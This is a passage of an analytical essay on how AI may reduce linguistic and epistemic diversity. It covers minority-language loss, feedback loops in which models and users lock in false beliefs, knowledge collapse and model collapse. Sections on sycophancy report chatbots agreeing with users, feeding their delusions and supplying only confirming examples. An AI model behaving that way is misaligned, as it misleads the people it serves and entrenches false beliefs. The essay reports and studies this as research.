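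Specialised systems cover more languages. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna et al., 2026) describes a Meta system that can translate about 440 languages into English well enough to convey the core meaning of most sentences, compared with 221 for NLLB-200. When translating from English, it produces better-than-random output for about 1,200 languages, while other systems do so for only 300 or 400. These figures are based on translations of the Bible, and the automatic scores do not measure whether the output is natural or even grammatical.

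*Left Behind* (Beibitkhan, 2026) tested eight models on 50 questions and found that their scores were 13.8 to 16.7 percentage points lower in Kazakh and Mongolian than in English. The answers still sounded fluent, so the lower quality can be hard to notice. Speakers who do notice have a reason to ask in English instead. In Ha-Shilth-Sa's *How AI can help save Indigenous Languages* (2026), the Inuk researcher Natasha Ita MacDonald says that young Inuit already have to learn English or French because those are the languages of doctors, teachers, public signs and the internet. A chatbot that worked only in English would add to that pressure, while one that worked well in Inuktitut would relieve some of it. There is no good evidence yet that chatbots have led families to stop passing on a language.

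Vanmassenhove's *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) focuses more on changes within languages. The "tail" is the long list of rarely used words and forms. Models tend to overuse common forms, so if later models learn from the output of earlier ones, rare forms become rarer and can vanish. In an earlier experiment she ran with translation systems, repeated training of this kind eliminated "présidentes", a correct French word for female presidents that has no shorter equivalent.

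Chance alone can produce such losses. If a word makes up a share p of a language, a text of N words will lack it with probability (1 − p)^N. A word that occurs once in 100,000 words will almost certainly appear in 100 million words of English, but a text of 35,000 words will lack it about 70% of the time. The linguist Nicholas Evans told Karataş and Turp (2026) that he had only about that much analysed text after five years of fieldwork in Papua New Guinea (*Yapay zeka çağında küçük diller dijital dünyanın dışında kalıyor*, a report for the Turkish news agency Anadolu). A model that learns only from a text without the word cannot recover it. This is a good reason to expect small languages to lose words first, which Vanmassenhove assumes but does not test.

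The loss depends on machine text crowding out human text. Developers can limit this by keeping the human originals in the training data, and speakers go on using rare words regardless of what models produce. Vanmassenhove cites experiments in which models developed less varied artificial languages than people did, but the difference shrank when people and models worked together. English is at little risk of crowding out at present, but a language with a few dozen regular writers online is much more exposed. MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* reports that volunteers on four African-language editions of Wikipedia estimated that 40% to 60% of the articles were uncorrected machine translations. These estimates are rough, but they are the most direct sign of damage from AI itself, because new models may learn the languages from those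 articles.

### Why the loss might be grave

A culture matters first to the people who live in it. Grandparents whose grandchildren do not speak their language lose conversations, songs and jokes that translation can't fully replace. But people often choose to change. The Marubo who brought in the internet wanted it, and Vanmassenhove acknowledges that speakers may adopt a larger language to understand more people. It would be seriously wrong to keep young people in a traditional way of life against their wishes.

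Still, the choice to give up a language is not very free when the clinic and the school use only the dominant one. Each family may also gain by raising its children in the dominant language, even though all of them regret the result when every family does so. A fair test is whether people would keep their language if doing so did not reduce their education or income. By that test, some of the present loss probably does harm members of the group, but the harm fades, because descendants who grow up in another culture can have lives that are just as good, and most will not feel that anything is missing.

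Other people may lose something too. IPS's *Alarm* (2022) cites the United Nations as saying that each vanished language takes with it "an entire cultural and intellectual heritage". Part of the value of that heritage is practical, since other societies might one day need the knowledge it contains. Many people would also think the world worse off for losing a body of myths that no outsider would ever have used, which amounts to saying that cultures have intrinsic value.

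New cultures keep forming, which is a difficulty for this view. A new culture can make up for a lost one if the value lies in variety, but not if each particular culture has its own value, just as a new play cannot make up for a lost play by Sophocles. People who value each particular culture have stronger grounds for grief, but they also have to accept that every century of human history has been full of such losses.

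How much linguistic variety is lost depends on whether one counts languages or weights them by their speakers. Suppose that each of the 3,193 endangered languages had 10,000 speakers, in a world of 8 billion people, and that all of those speakers switched to a major language. The number of languages would fall by more than two-fifths. The effective number, which weights each language by its share of speakers, would fall by only about 5%, because just 0.4% of humanity would switch. People who say that most of human culture is about to die are giving a language with 10,000 speakers the same weight as Mandarin.

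The third ground is that the loss is irreversible. Bromham and colleagues call a language without native speakers "sleeping", since people can sometimes learn it from records and raise children in it again. But a third of the 1,500 or more languages they expect to stop being spoken have little or no documentation. Most of those still have native speakers, so there is time to record them.

AI can help preserve minority languages. The Conversation's *AI often leaves out minority languages* describes how speakers of Hula, a Papua New Guinean language with about 10,000 speakers, used AI coding tools to build their own platform for documenting it. More than 80 users have contributed over 12,000 translations. In northern Quebec, the organisation Heritage Lab has used 35,000 voice samples from six fluent speakers to build a tool that reads Inuktitut aloud to children.

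Recordings are not a living language, though. UNRIC's *Mother Language Day* (2026), from a United Nations information centre, says young speakers also need teachers, classes and safe places to talk. Evans says he often learned most in fieldwork from unplanned encounters, such as someone correcting his mistake, and that AI tends to return to patterns it has already learned.

Some communities do not want the help. *Should AI be used with the Cherokee language?* (Davin, Dornburg and Francis, 2026) reports a survey of 91 people at a Cherokee community celebration, in which opponents of using generative AI to teach the language outnumbered supporters four to one. Many respondents worried about the environmental impact of data centres, and some feared that outside companies would end up owning what they shared. Heritage Lab keeps its data on a small system that only authorised users can reach,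 and MacDonald says that both the US military and the Chinese government have asked for the lab's databases. Putting every culture into the training data, the obvious remedy for cultural omnicide, may therefore conflict with the wishes of the people it is supposed to help.

### Whether it meets the definitions

The loss of 1,500 languages would be worldwide. If heritage counts as part of civilisation, this loss could count as a global catastrophe under the American statute's test of significant harm to human civilisation. It would not meet a definition that requires death and destruction. In Bostrom's terms, the end of a single culture is terminal but local, and many such endings together can do great harm without threatening humanity's future.

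An existential catastrophe requires a permanent and drastic loss of potential. If the value of the future depends on how well people's lives go, the disappearance of today's small cultures falls far short of that, because later generations could flourish in other cultures. If that value depends on variety, the loss would be existential only if variety made up most of the value at stake and new cultures permanently stopped forming. The decline of existing languages does not prevent new cultures from forming.

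If each culture is irreplaceable, its loss is permanent by definition. The loss would be drastic only if existing cultures held most of the value that humanity could ever achieve, which is hard to believe when most of human history may still lie ahead. The civilisation of the pharaohs is permanently lost, but few people think that its loss destroyed humanity's potential. A more plausible version of this view is that the future will always be somewhat worse without the cultures that have disappeared, which would make their loss a trajectory change. AI's contribution would probably be small, since most of the languages in the forecast were already not being passed on to children before chatbots existed.

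## How models and users could reinforce each other's false beliefs

People can return to an abandoned opinion at any time, whereas a language without speakers is hard to revive. A narrowing of opinion therefore lasts only if something keeps people from going back. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that language models and their users could keep each other from changing their beliefs. Models learn what people believe, repeat it to them, and then learn again from people who have become surer of it. Each round of this feedback loop increases confidence without adding evidence. According to the hypothesis, a whole population eventually holds a false belief so firmly that new evidence cannot change it. The researchers support the idea with a theorem, a simulation and an analysis of real ChatGPT conversations.

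### Counting the same evidence twice

In the theorem, a group of people and a language model all try to estimate an unknown number μ, such as the average depth of a lake. At every step, each person takes a measurement, which equals μ plus a random error with variance σ². A person's private estimate is the average of their own measurements so far. Its precision, the reciprocal of its variance, is t/σ² after t measurements, so the person's confidence grows in proportion to the number of measurements.

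Each member also has a shared belief, which combines their own private estimate with what others report. When two estimates are independent, Bayes' rule combines them into an average weighted by precision, whose own precision is the sum of the two. Members report only their shared beliefs, not the measurements behind them.

The error arises because the reports are not independent. Suppose a woman takes ten measurements and tells a chatbot her conclusion. The chatbot has no evidence of its own and adopts her view. When she consults it later, she takes its answer for a second opinion, adds it to her own ten measurements and becomes as confident as if she had taken 20. The chatbot then adopts her new level of confidence, and after the next exchange she is as confident as if she had taken 30, although she has still taken only ten.

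Language models also mistake repetition for new evidence. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, gave two small models a series of reports bearing on a yes-or-no question and marked which reports repeated earlier ones. After ordinary training on the task, eight repetitions still shifted the models' answers by about one unit of log-odds on average, enough to turn a 50% probability into 73%. Extra training that penalised any reaction to repetition cut this shift by about 90%, and the models still responded to new evidence. However, the researchers had labelled where every report came from, whereas on the open web a model would first have to work out which texts were copies.

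### When confidence runs away

The amount of double counting depends on trust, which the theorem represents as a number that multiplies the precision another member claims. At 0 the listener ignores the report, at 0.1 they treat it as a tenth as precise as claimed, at 1 they give it the same credence as their own belief, and above 1 they trust it more than their own. Qiu and colleagues arrange these numbers in a trust matrix, with a row for each listener and a column for each speaker.

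Here, the group consists of one language model and N − 1 people who talk only to it. The model gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the model's belief a weight of λ₂. Let the model's confidence be a and each person's be b. One step of sharing replaces a with (N−1)λ₁b, because the model adds up everyone's reports, and replaces b with λ₂a. If a and b both grow by the same factor η, then ηa = (N−1)λ₁b and ηb = λ₂a. Multiplying the two equations gives η² = (N−1)λ₁λ₂, so the matrix's largest eigenvalue is √((N−1)λ₁λ₂).

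When (N−1)λ₁λ₂ is greater than 1, the confidence circulating between the people and the model grows exponentially, while the evidence from new measurements grows only linearly. The table applies the paper's equations to 100 people and one model, so N = 101. The last two columns show the weight that a person's own measurements carry in their shared belief. The remaining weight comes through the model, from a mix of other people's evidence and repeated copies of it.

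| Trust in each direction | (N−1)λ₁λ₂ | Largest eigenvalue | Weight of own measurements after 20 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 74% | 72% |
| 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 17% | 4% |
| 0.12 | 1.44 | 1.2 | 4% | less than 0.00001% |

When trust is 0.05, people stay open to their own evidence indefinitely. At 0.1, the threshold, they become overconfident, but their beliefs still approach the truth. At 0.12, their beliefs stop changing. Qiu and colleagues consider the condition for lock-in fairly weak because, in a group of this size, it holds even when everyone discounts everyone else's reports almost tenfold.

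The condition for lock-in looks weak because the weight the model gives each person stays the same however many people there are. If λ₁ is instead 1/(N−1), the model averages people's confidence rather than adding it up. Then (N−1)λ₁λ₂ equals λ₂, so the threshold is λ₂ = 1 whatever the population size, and lock-in requires people to trust the model more than they trust themselves. The paper partly concedes this in a footnote, noting that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows.

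It is unclear which assumption fits a real chatbot. If 100 people have made separate observations, adding up their evidence is the correct statistical procedure. But a model trained to predict text mostly learns how confidently people tend to express themselves, so it does not learn that something is certain from a million people who each call it probable. Post-training may have the opposite effect, since it tends to exaggerate majorities among raters. The paper does not estimate either weight for an actual chatbot and its users, so it does not show which side of the threshold they are on.

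### What the theorem proves

As printed, the theorem wrongly gives the private estimate no chance of converging on the truth above the threshold. That estimate is a plain average of independent, unbiased measurements, so by the law of large numbers it converges on μ whatever the chatbot does. The proof in the appendix concerns the shared belief, for which the result makes sense, so the slip in notation does not undermine the argument. However, every member of the locked-in population still has the evidence needed to correct the false shared belief.

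"False" also has a very weak meaning here, since it covers any error that never fully disappears. In the proof, the frozen error comes from random noise in the earliest measurements, and a large group averages out most of that noise. A population of 100 people with trust of 0.12 becomes far too confident, but the equations imply that its typical final error is only about 0.04σ, or 4% of the typical error in a single measurement. Someone working alone would need about 650 measurements to be as accurate.

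A serious and lasting falsehood needs another cause, such as an error that most people share from the start. Qiu and colleagues mention the belief that the sun goes round the earth, which arose because everyone who looked at the sky saw the same misleading thing, not because a few early measurements were unlucky. A loop could well entrench such a mistake, but the theorem doesn't cover it because it assumes that errors are independent.

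Speed matters more in a rival model, presented in Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues' *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (2026). Each person receives only one piece of evidence, at the start. People then repeatedly average the beliefs of those around them with the output of an AI system, which moves towards a weighted average of everyone's beliefs. They always end up agreeing, with or without AI, so the question is how close their consensus comes to the average of the original evidence.

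Some ways of weighting the AI system's training data reliably improve the consensus across different patterns of friendship and AI use if the system updates slowly, but almost none do if it updates quickly. A slower system draws on a longer history of beliefs and feeds back less of its own recent influence. When one community is twice as large as another and both rely on the system equally, giving the larger one more than 80% of the training weight always makes the consensus less accurate. Separate systems, each trained on the community that knows a topic firsthand, improve accuracy on every topic. These results give developers a reason to retrain slowly and to keep some systems local. But the analysis includes no new evidence, so it cannot show whether a bad consensus would survive it.

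### A simulated population

In their simulation, Qiu and colleagues had GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, play both 100 members of the public and an authority those members consulted. The members started with opinions on one of four claims from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. The claims were that public discourse had become stupider since Donald Trump's first election, that population decline would benefit future generations, that the Supreme Court's Citizens United ruling was the worst thing to happen to American politics, and that Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring after her second cancer diagnosis. In each round, the authority received members' opinions and stated its own. The members then revised their opinions according to how much the researchers had told them to trust the authority.

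Opinions converged on all four topics. The groups finished near 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale where 0 and 1 are the most extreme positions. In the Ginsburg case, two opposing camps with an average near 0.5 became a single camp near 0.9 after 200 rounds. This also happened in eight runs with different topics and starting opinions.

The instructions made this outcome likely. They told members that the authority had expertise and that members were keen to update their views. They also barred members from calling the issue complex and required an unambiguous stance in fewer than ten words. Members' only information was one another's opinions, as relayed by the authority, so nothing could have corrected them.

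Simulating people with language models is a further problem, because networks of models tend to agree anyway. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026) found that they typically reach a consensus that depends on the topic and the model's biases. In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how such networks' opinions would change. Accounting for the model's existing bias towards an opinion cut the error in the predicted average by up to 88%. If GPT-4.1-Nano is biased towards a particular view of Justice Ginsburg, 100 copies of it might drift towards that view without any feedback loop.

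Groups of language models also seem to reach agreement more often than groups of people. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) re-enacted 100 discussions in which small groups of people had tried to solve a logic puzzle. Each artificial participant began with the answer that a real participant had given before the discussion. Of the 45 human groups in which every person had spoken, 51% ended in full agreement, compared with 85% of the simulated groups, or 96% when the model reasoned at length first. After Shao reworded the puzzle to make it harder to recognise, the reasoning model's groups still nearly always agreed, and 74% of them agreed on a wrong answer.

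In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), six models imitated 391 British participants who read Reddit comments and then restated their opinions. The models changed their positions more often than the people did, though by smaller amounts, and mostly favoured neutral answers. A simulation that leaves out people's reluctance to change their views will tend to overstate how quickly a population converges, and such errors can add up over 200 rounds.

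### What ChatGPT users wrote about

The third part of the paper uses WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT over a year through a separate website. Qiu and colleagues used language models to list the concepts in each conversation, arranged 5.4 million concepts in a tree of nested clusters, and picked out the 2.5% most concerned with morality, politics or religion. They measured diversity by taking pairs of concepts from users' messages and finding the smallest cluster that contained both. Diversity ranges from 0, when all the concepts are identical, to 1, when the smallest shared cluster is usually the whole tree and the concepts are therefore unrelated.

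They then examined three dates on which the website switched to a newer version of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. If the new versions had learned from users whom earlier versions had influenced, the variety of users' concepts might start to fall faster at each switch. Most other influences change gradually, so a sharp bend in the trend would suggest that the new version caused it. On the main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three dates. But for the last GPT-3.5 switch, only two of the six measures showed a significant fall, and one pointed upwards.

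Over the whole year, the diversity of value-laden concepts fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. When the researchers counted every concept in every conversation, diversity fell for GPT-3.5 as well. That trend reversed once they removed conversations that seemed to come from automated programs sending the same request over and over, so part of the apparent narrowing came from those programs.

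To check whether individuals had changed, Qiu and colleagues analysed the most active 1% of users separately, allowing for each user's identity, language and other characteristics. Diversity appeared to fall after version changes on all six measures, but only two results were statistically significant (p = 0.030 and 0.035), and the main measure was not (p = 0.07). None of the six would pass a strict correction for multiple tests, which requires a p-value below about 0.008, although such a correction is harsh on measures that overlap as much as these do. Qiu and colleagues describe the evidence as early-stage and the cause of the drops as uncertain.

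The index also may not capture viewpoint diversity. Someone who calls abortion murder and someone who calls it a right both contribute the concept "abortion". The index would fall if users lost interest in politics and asked about fewer moral questions, even if they disagreed as much as ever. It could also rise while users' opinions converged, if they discussed more subjects.

A new version of a chatbot can change how people use it for reasons unrelated to their beliefs. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) compared how 246 WildChat users phrased their requests before and after they moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and found signs that the switch may have set off a new period of exploration. The comparison with the updates that Qiu and colleagues studied is imperfect, because these users chose to change models, while those updates happened without users choosing them. Repeating the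 analysis on more recent data would be difficult. According to *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), conversations built from templates make up 39% of WildChat-4.8M, a larger collection, and apparently automated use surged after September 2024.

Randomised experiments give better evidence of cause, though none seems to have tested the whole loop, which would mean retraining a model on data from people it had influenced. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans each chatted with one of six leading models, either about policy proposals or, in the control group, about travel. About 44% of those who discussed policy said that the conversation had changed their views, and the six models moved opinion in much the same way. Yet the spread of opinion did not shrink. Its standard deviation rose by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 10, although the difference from the control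 group was not significant (p = 0.07). A single conversation of about ten minutes is weak evidence about the effect of years of use, but there was no sign that people's opinions were converging.

### Loops between one person and one chatbot

The best evidence that people and chatbots can reinforce each other's false beliefs comes from individual conversations. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) analysed 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had developed delusions while using chatbots. A statistical model in which each side influenced the other fitted the logs much better than one in which the chatbot only echoed the user. Users had the stronger immediate effect, but the chatbot's influence on them lasted longer, and its earlier messages did the most to keep a delusion going. The timing of messages cannot prove causation, and many of the participants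 came from a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them.

With only one user, the theorem's condition for lock-in is λ₁λ₂ > 1, so at least one side must give the other's view more weight than its own. A sycophantic chatbot, which tends to agree with the user, might meet this condition by repeating a tentative idea with more conviction than the user expressed. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion with a different mathematical model in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. In their simulations, even a perfectly rational user could become confident of something false. Neither preventing the chatbot from making false claims nor warning the user about sycophancy eliminated the effect.

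Private loops of this kind need not make a society more uniform. If a chatbot strengthens whatever each user already suspects, users may end up with different false beliefs. The delusions in Mehta and colleagues' logs did have common themes, including the belief that the chatbot was sentient, so some shared influence may have shaped them. But lock-in across a population requires a model that draws people towards the same belief, and a chatbot that agrees with everyone does not obviously do that.

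### What fresh evidence does to the loop

In the theorem, people receive new evidence at every step, but the shared belief stays wrong because they never compare it with the evidence they have accumulated. After 10,000 measurements, a person's private average would typically be accurate to within 0.01σ, while the consensus would be off by about four times as much, so anyone who compared them could see that something was wrong. Scientists, engineers and juries make such comparisons deliberately, and a visible failure, such as a bridge collapse, forces everyone to make one.

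The permanence in the theorem also depends on people continuing to trust the model. An extension in the appendix allows trust to vary, but only slowly, and only if it always stays above the threshold. If people stopped trusting the model altogether, their shared beliefs would return to their private estimates at the next step. A partial loss of trust would also be enough for them to recover. For example, if both weights fell from 0.12 to 0.05 after 100 steps of runaway confidence, the inherited confidence would halve at each step, and people's own measurements would outweigh it after about 24 more steps. Qiu and colleagues therefore show that a population can converge and stay converged as long as its trust is undisturbed, but not that it could never recover.

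A model can also bring in evidence from outside the loop. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports an experiment in which conversations with AI lowered people's belief in conspiracy theories by 12.5 points relative to a control group, and a single tailored message lowered it by 10.3. The system had information that contradicted its users' beliefs, so it was not just repeating their opinions back to them. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking and sources of AI ability independent of human opinion work against lock-in, but leave open how these forces would balance. Their simulation included no new evidence. Huang and colleagues added a new observation after three rounds of simulated feedback, and the models they had trained to discount repetition made better use of it.

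Recovery would be much harder if the loop also affected what people observe, because the theorem assumes that everyone keeps taking unbiased measurements regardless of what they believe. In an experiment in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers. An ordinary GPT chatbot tended to supply examples that fitted their guesses, which made them less likely to find the rule and more confident in their mistakes. People who received random examples of the rule saw numbers they had not expected. Someone who sees only confirming examples no longer has an accurate private estimate to fall back on. People also lack one on questions that no measurement can settle, including many moral ones, and when they have stopped looking for evidence because asking a model is easier.

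## How reliance on AI could shrink shared knowledge

When asking a model is easier than looking for evidence, people may gather less evidence, and society may know less as a result. Researchers call this knowledge collapse, but they use the name for different processes. Rare knowledge may fall out of use because common knowledge is easier to get from AI, or people may stop learning because they can rely on AI's recommendations. Only the loss of rare knowledge requires AI to give everyone similar answers.

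### When cheap answers crowd out rare knowledge

Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, represents all knowledge about a subject as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas near the middle and rare ones in the tails. In each round of a simulation, 25 people decide whether and how to learn something. Those who learn the traditional way, such as by reading a whole book, draw an idea at random from the entire curve. Those who use AI draw only from within 0.75 standard deviations of the middle, which leaves out more than two-fifths of the curve. Public knowledge is the curve reconstructed from the 100 most recent draws.

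The parameter δ sets the AI's price relative to the traditional way of learning, so at δ = 0.8 the AI is 20% cheaper. Peterson measures the gap between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0, where the two curves are identical, to 1, where they do not overlap. After nine generations, the gap is 0.09 with no discount and 0.22 with a 20% discount, which gives the paper's headline result that public beliefs end up 2.3 times further from the truth. A 50% discount widens the gap to 0.40. A public that learned only from the AI would be about 0.5 from the truth within one generation.

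The simulation already accounts for the objection that people will seek out rare knowledge when they benefit from it. Each person gains more the further their contribution moves public knowledge towards the truth, so ideas become more valuable as they become rarer. People use the results of earlier rounds to judge what will benefit them. If they learn quickly, they return to the traditional way and the damage is smaller, though a large discount can outweigh this.

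The result depends heavily on how much the AI leaves out. If it omits only ideas more than two standard deviations from the middle, the effect is minimal. The result also depends on generational turnover, because every ten rounds a new generation assumes that public knowledge is all there is to know and searches only within it. Without turnover, the tails get thinner but the problem does not keep getting worse. Peterson suggests that chains of AI systems could have the same effect as generations, as when someone reads an AI summary of an AI-written article based on Wikipedia pages that editors revised with AI. People may also stop caring about subjects they never come across. *Narrowing the Horizon* compares this to the news media's power to decide which issues the public thinks are important.

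The curve is a metaphor, so the figure of 2.3 is not a forecast. Peterson also tested real models from early 2024 by asking what human well-being depends on. Aristotle came up 4,779 times and the Islamic philosopher Al-Ghazali 62 times. When the question specified a region of the world, the answers became much more varied, and an index of evenness, which equals 1 when every answer is equally common, rose from 0.55 to 0.86. The models could produce many of the rarer names, but only if users knew to ask about a particular region.

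### When good advice removes the reason to learn

AI could also erode shared knowledge even if it gave everyone different advice. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) distinguishes general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. A doctor who works out what is wrong with a patient learns about both. Her reward comes mainly from solving the case, while what she learns about the disease helps the whole profession. If an AI system diagnoses the patient accurately, she has much less reason to work it out herself. Her patients may do better today, but the profession learns less, and its general knowledge goes out of date as diseases and treatments change.

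The paper measures the stock of general knowledge, X, as the precision (1/variance) of people's best estimate. Each period, learning raises X in proportion to total effort, and then changes in the world add a fixed amount, Σ², to the variance. If all learning stopped when X was at its maximum of 1/Σ², X would fall to half that level after one period and to a tenth after nine.

Whether the stock falls to zero depends on the elasticity of effort, which measures how sharply people cut their effort when the reward for it shrinks. The critical value here is 4. When X is small, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to X². The reward for effort is proportional to √X, because knowledge of a case is worth less to someone with little general knowledge, so the effort people choose is proportional to X raised to half the elasticity. If X halves, the effort needed falls to a quarter. With an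 elasticity of 2, actual effort falls only by half, so knowledge recovers. With an elasticity of 6, it falls to an eighth, so the decline continues. Any elasticity above 4 is a strong response, because a 10% cut in the reward would reduce effort by more than a third.

Below an elasticity of 4, more accurate AI lowers the stock of general knowledge but does not create a trap. Above 4, a society that starts with enough general knowledge keeps much of it up to an accuracy threshold, while one that starts with too little loses it all. Past the threshold, every society ends with none. The change is abrupt because the stable high level of knowledge is still well above zero when it disappears.

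Better pooling of knowledge raises this threshold. When people share what they learn with a larger community, the same effort adds more to shared knowledge, which in turn makes effort more rewarding. In the model, better pooling always makes people better off, while greater AI accuracy helps at first but can later do harm. But in very large communities, each tenfold increase in size raises the threshold by only the same fixed amount. AI may also improve pooling, but unless pooling improves fast enough, shared knowledge still shrinks towards zero as AI becomes more accurate.

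Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that regulators could preserve the incentive to learn by adding noise to the AI's advice. In the collapse-prone case, the best AI accuracy for a very large community is at least 80% of the threshold, so a regulator aiming for it would have little room for error. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, think this remedy is politically infeasible and would rather improve how people pool human knowledge that experts have checked.

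The model also assumes that advice about a particular case is useless to someone with no general knowledge. That seems too strong, because a patient can benefit from the right pill without knowing how it works. Under a weaker assumption, losing general knowledge would still harm people, but they would keep some of the benefit of accurate advice.

This argument does not depend on AI giving everyone the same answers. The AI tailors its advice to each person, and more varied answers would not restore anyone's reason to learn. Evidence that people are putting less effort into learning therefore supports a worry about reliance on AI, but not the claim that homogenisation is dangerous.

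The most direct evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions in public. Kallel and El Louadi cite research that found the number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to similar sites and to places where access was restricted. This fits the model, since a programmer who gets help privately leaves no answer for others to find. But programmers may have moved the same discussions to private chats and company websites, or spent the time they saved on harder problems. The original paper does not estimate how strongly people cut their effort, so nobody knows which fields, if any, are above the critical value.

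### One system or many

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* models people who repeatedly average their beliefs with an AI's output. The population settles on a consensus that gives some people's evidence too much weight, though knowledge does not vanish. Suppose one community is twice as large as another, and people are five times as likely to be connected to a member of their own community as to an outsider. The larger community's evidence should count for 67% of the consensus, but without AI it counts for 76%, because its members mostly hear one another. The table applies the paper's formula to this case, with an AI that gives the larger community two-thirds of the weight in its training data. A fast system keeps 10% of its previous output at each update, and a slow one keeps 90%.

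| Weight people give the AI | Larger community's share with fast updates | With slow updates |
|---|---|---|
| 30% in both communities | 71% | 68% |
| 5% in the larger, 60% in the smaller | 79% | 72% |

The fast system brings the consensus closer to the ideal 67% when both communities rely on it equally, but leaves it further from 67% than it would be without AI when mainly the smaller community relies on it. Developers rarely know in advance how much each community will rely on the system, so fast updating is unreliable, though not always harmful.

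Local systems do better, and the paper proves that replacing them with one global system makes the consensus less accurate on at least one subject. A single set of training weights cannot favour both fishing villages on fish stocks and hospital towns on medicine. This result supports variety among AI systems because communities have different expertise, not because variety is good in itself.

Having several models might also slow model collapse, a decline in quality when language models learn from text that earlier models wrote. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term in 2023. Rare facts and phrases disappear first, and later models add errors of their own. In an example that Peterson reproduces, the ninth generation of a small model trained this way continued a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

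Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, compared a single model with groups of two, four and sixteen. They split a fixed collection of Wikipedia text equally among copies of one small model and trained each copy on its share. The copies then wrote new text, which the researchers shuffled and split among them for the next round of training. After each round, the researchers tested how well the models predicted real Wikipedia text.

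The single model had the best average score only over the first two or three rounds. It then got worse quickly, while the group of sixteen started badly and improved. Over ten rounds, the group of four did best, but with a model almost three times as large, the group of sixteen did best. Replacing a tenth of the machine-written text with original text at each round reduced the damage, especially for the single model, but hardly changed how many models worked best.

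These results come from models with at most 355 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), thousands of times smaller than today's leading systems. Each member of a larger group also trained on less text, which is an advantage once the text has become bad. Hodel and West acknowledge this, but in their further tests it did not explain the whole effect. Outside the laboratory, developers can keep all the human text they already have and filter what they add. The experiment also does not show that people would lose knowledge in the same way. Kallel and El Louadi point out that model collapse is a statistical effect of repeated training, while people respond to incentives and institutions.

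### How varied models' factual claims are

*What and Whose Knowledge?* finds that newer models make a wider range of claims than older ones. If AI systems were already narrowing the supply of knowledge, the range might have shrunk instead. The researchers put 200 differently worded requests about each of 155 topics to 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025. They split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million claims and calculated the effective number of different claims per topic.

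Claims became more varied over time in every family of models except Alibaba's Qwen, with the largest gains in Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's GPT-5. But no model matched a web search. The top 40 Google results for a topic contained about 3,110 effective claims, 18.7% more than the 2,621 from GPT-5, the most varied model. The true gap is larger, because the researchers could not fully adjust for the smaller sample of web text. A typical model produced about 940 effective claims when answering from memory and about 1,600 when it could also draw on web pages, a method called retrieval-augmented generation.

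People who switch from search engines to chatbots may therefore encounter a smaller range of claims even as chatbots improve. The comparison is somewhat artificial, since few people read 40 web pages on a topic or ask about it in 200 different ways. The measure also counts false claims, so a model can score well by making many different mistakes. This might partly explain why small models scored higher than large ones, though the researchers suspect that large models memorise more and so repeat the same material. All the topics had reasonably good English Wikipedia articles, so the study provides little evidence about obscure subjects, where Peterson's model predicts the greatest losses.

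The range of claims was also uneven across countries. The researchers compared the models' claims about eight countries with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The claims reflected the English articles significantly more for five of the countries, and did not reflect the local-language articles more for any of them. Web pages also added less variety for some countries than for the United States, probably because the researchers ran their searches from there.

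Retrieval helps only if the web pages contain something the model would not have written. *RAG Collapse* (2026) simulates a model that consults documents it wrote earlier, and finds that the model's answers collapse. Removing machine-written pages might not be enough to prevent this. If a journalist asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes an article about its list, no detector will flag the article, but its substance is still the model's answer. Journalists who all rely on Google's top results create a similar problem, but AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce.

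### Who else produces knowledge

The model of learning effort leaves out people whose main role is to maintain and pass on knowledge. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model contains only identical people who each live for one period, with no overlapping generations. In real societies, older people teach younger ones. Robbins cites anthropological research showing that about a third of adult women in every population studied were past childbearing age and still economically productive. Such people work partly for their dependants, apprentices and reputations, so accurate AI advice would not remove their reasons to share what they know.

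Even a small contribution of this kind would keep shared knowledge from falling to zero. By the paper's equations, if experienced people added new knowledge equal to 1% of the maximum stock in each period, they would sustain a stock of nearly 10% of the maximum even if everyone else stopped learning. A loss of nine-tenths would still be severe. Experienced people would also have to keep learning, because in this model knowledge declines when the world changes, and experience from 30 years ago may no longer apply. Universities and professional training could also provide a steady supply of new knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues note that required medical training keeps doctors' effort above a minimum level.

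AI can now add to general knowledge, which the basic version of the model rules out. The paper's examples include an AI system that discovered faster ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers) and others that prove theorems using software that checks each step.

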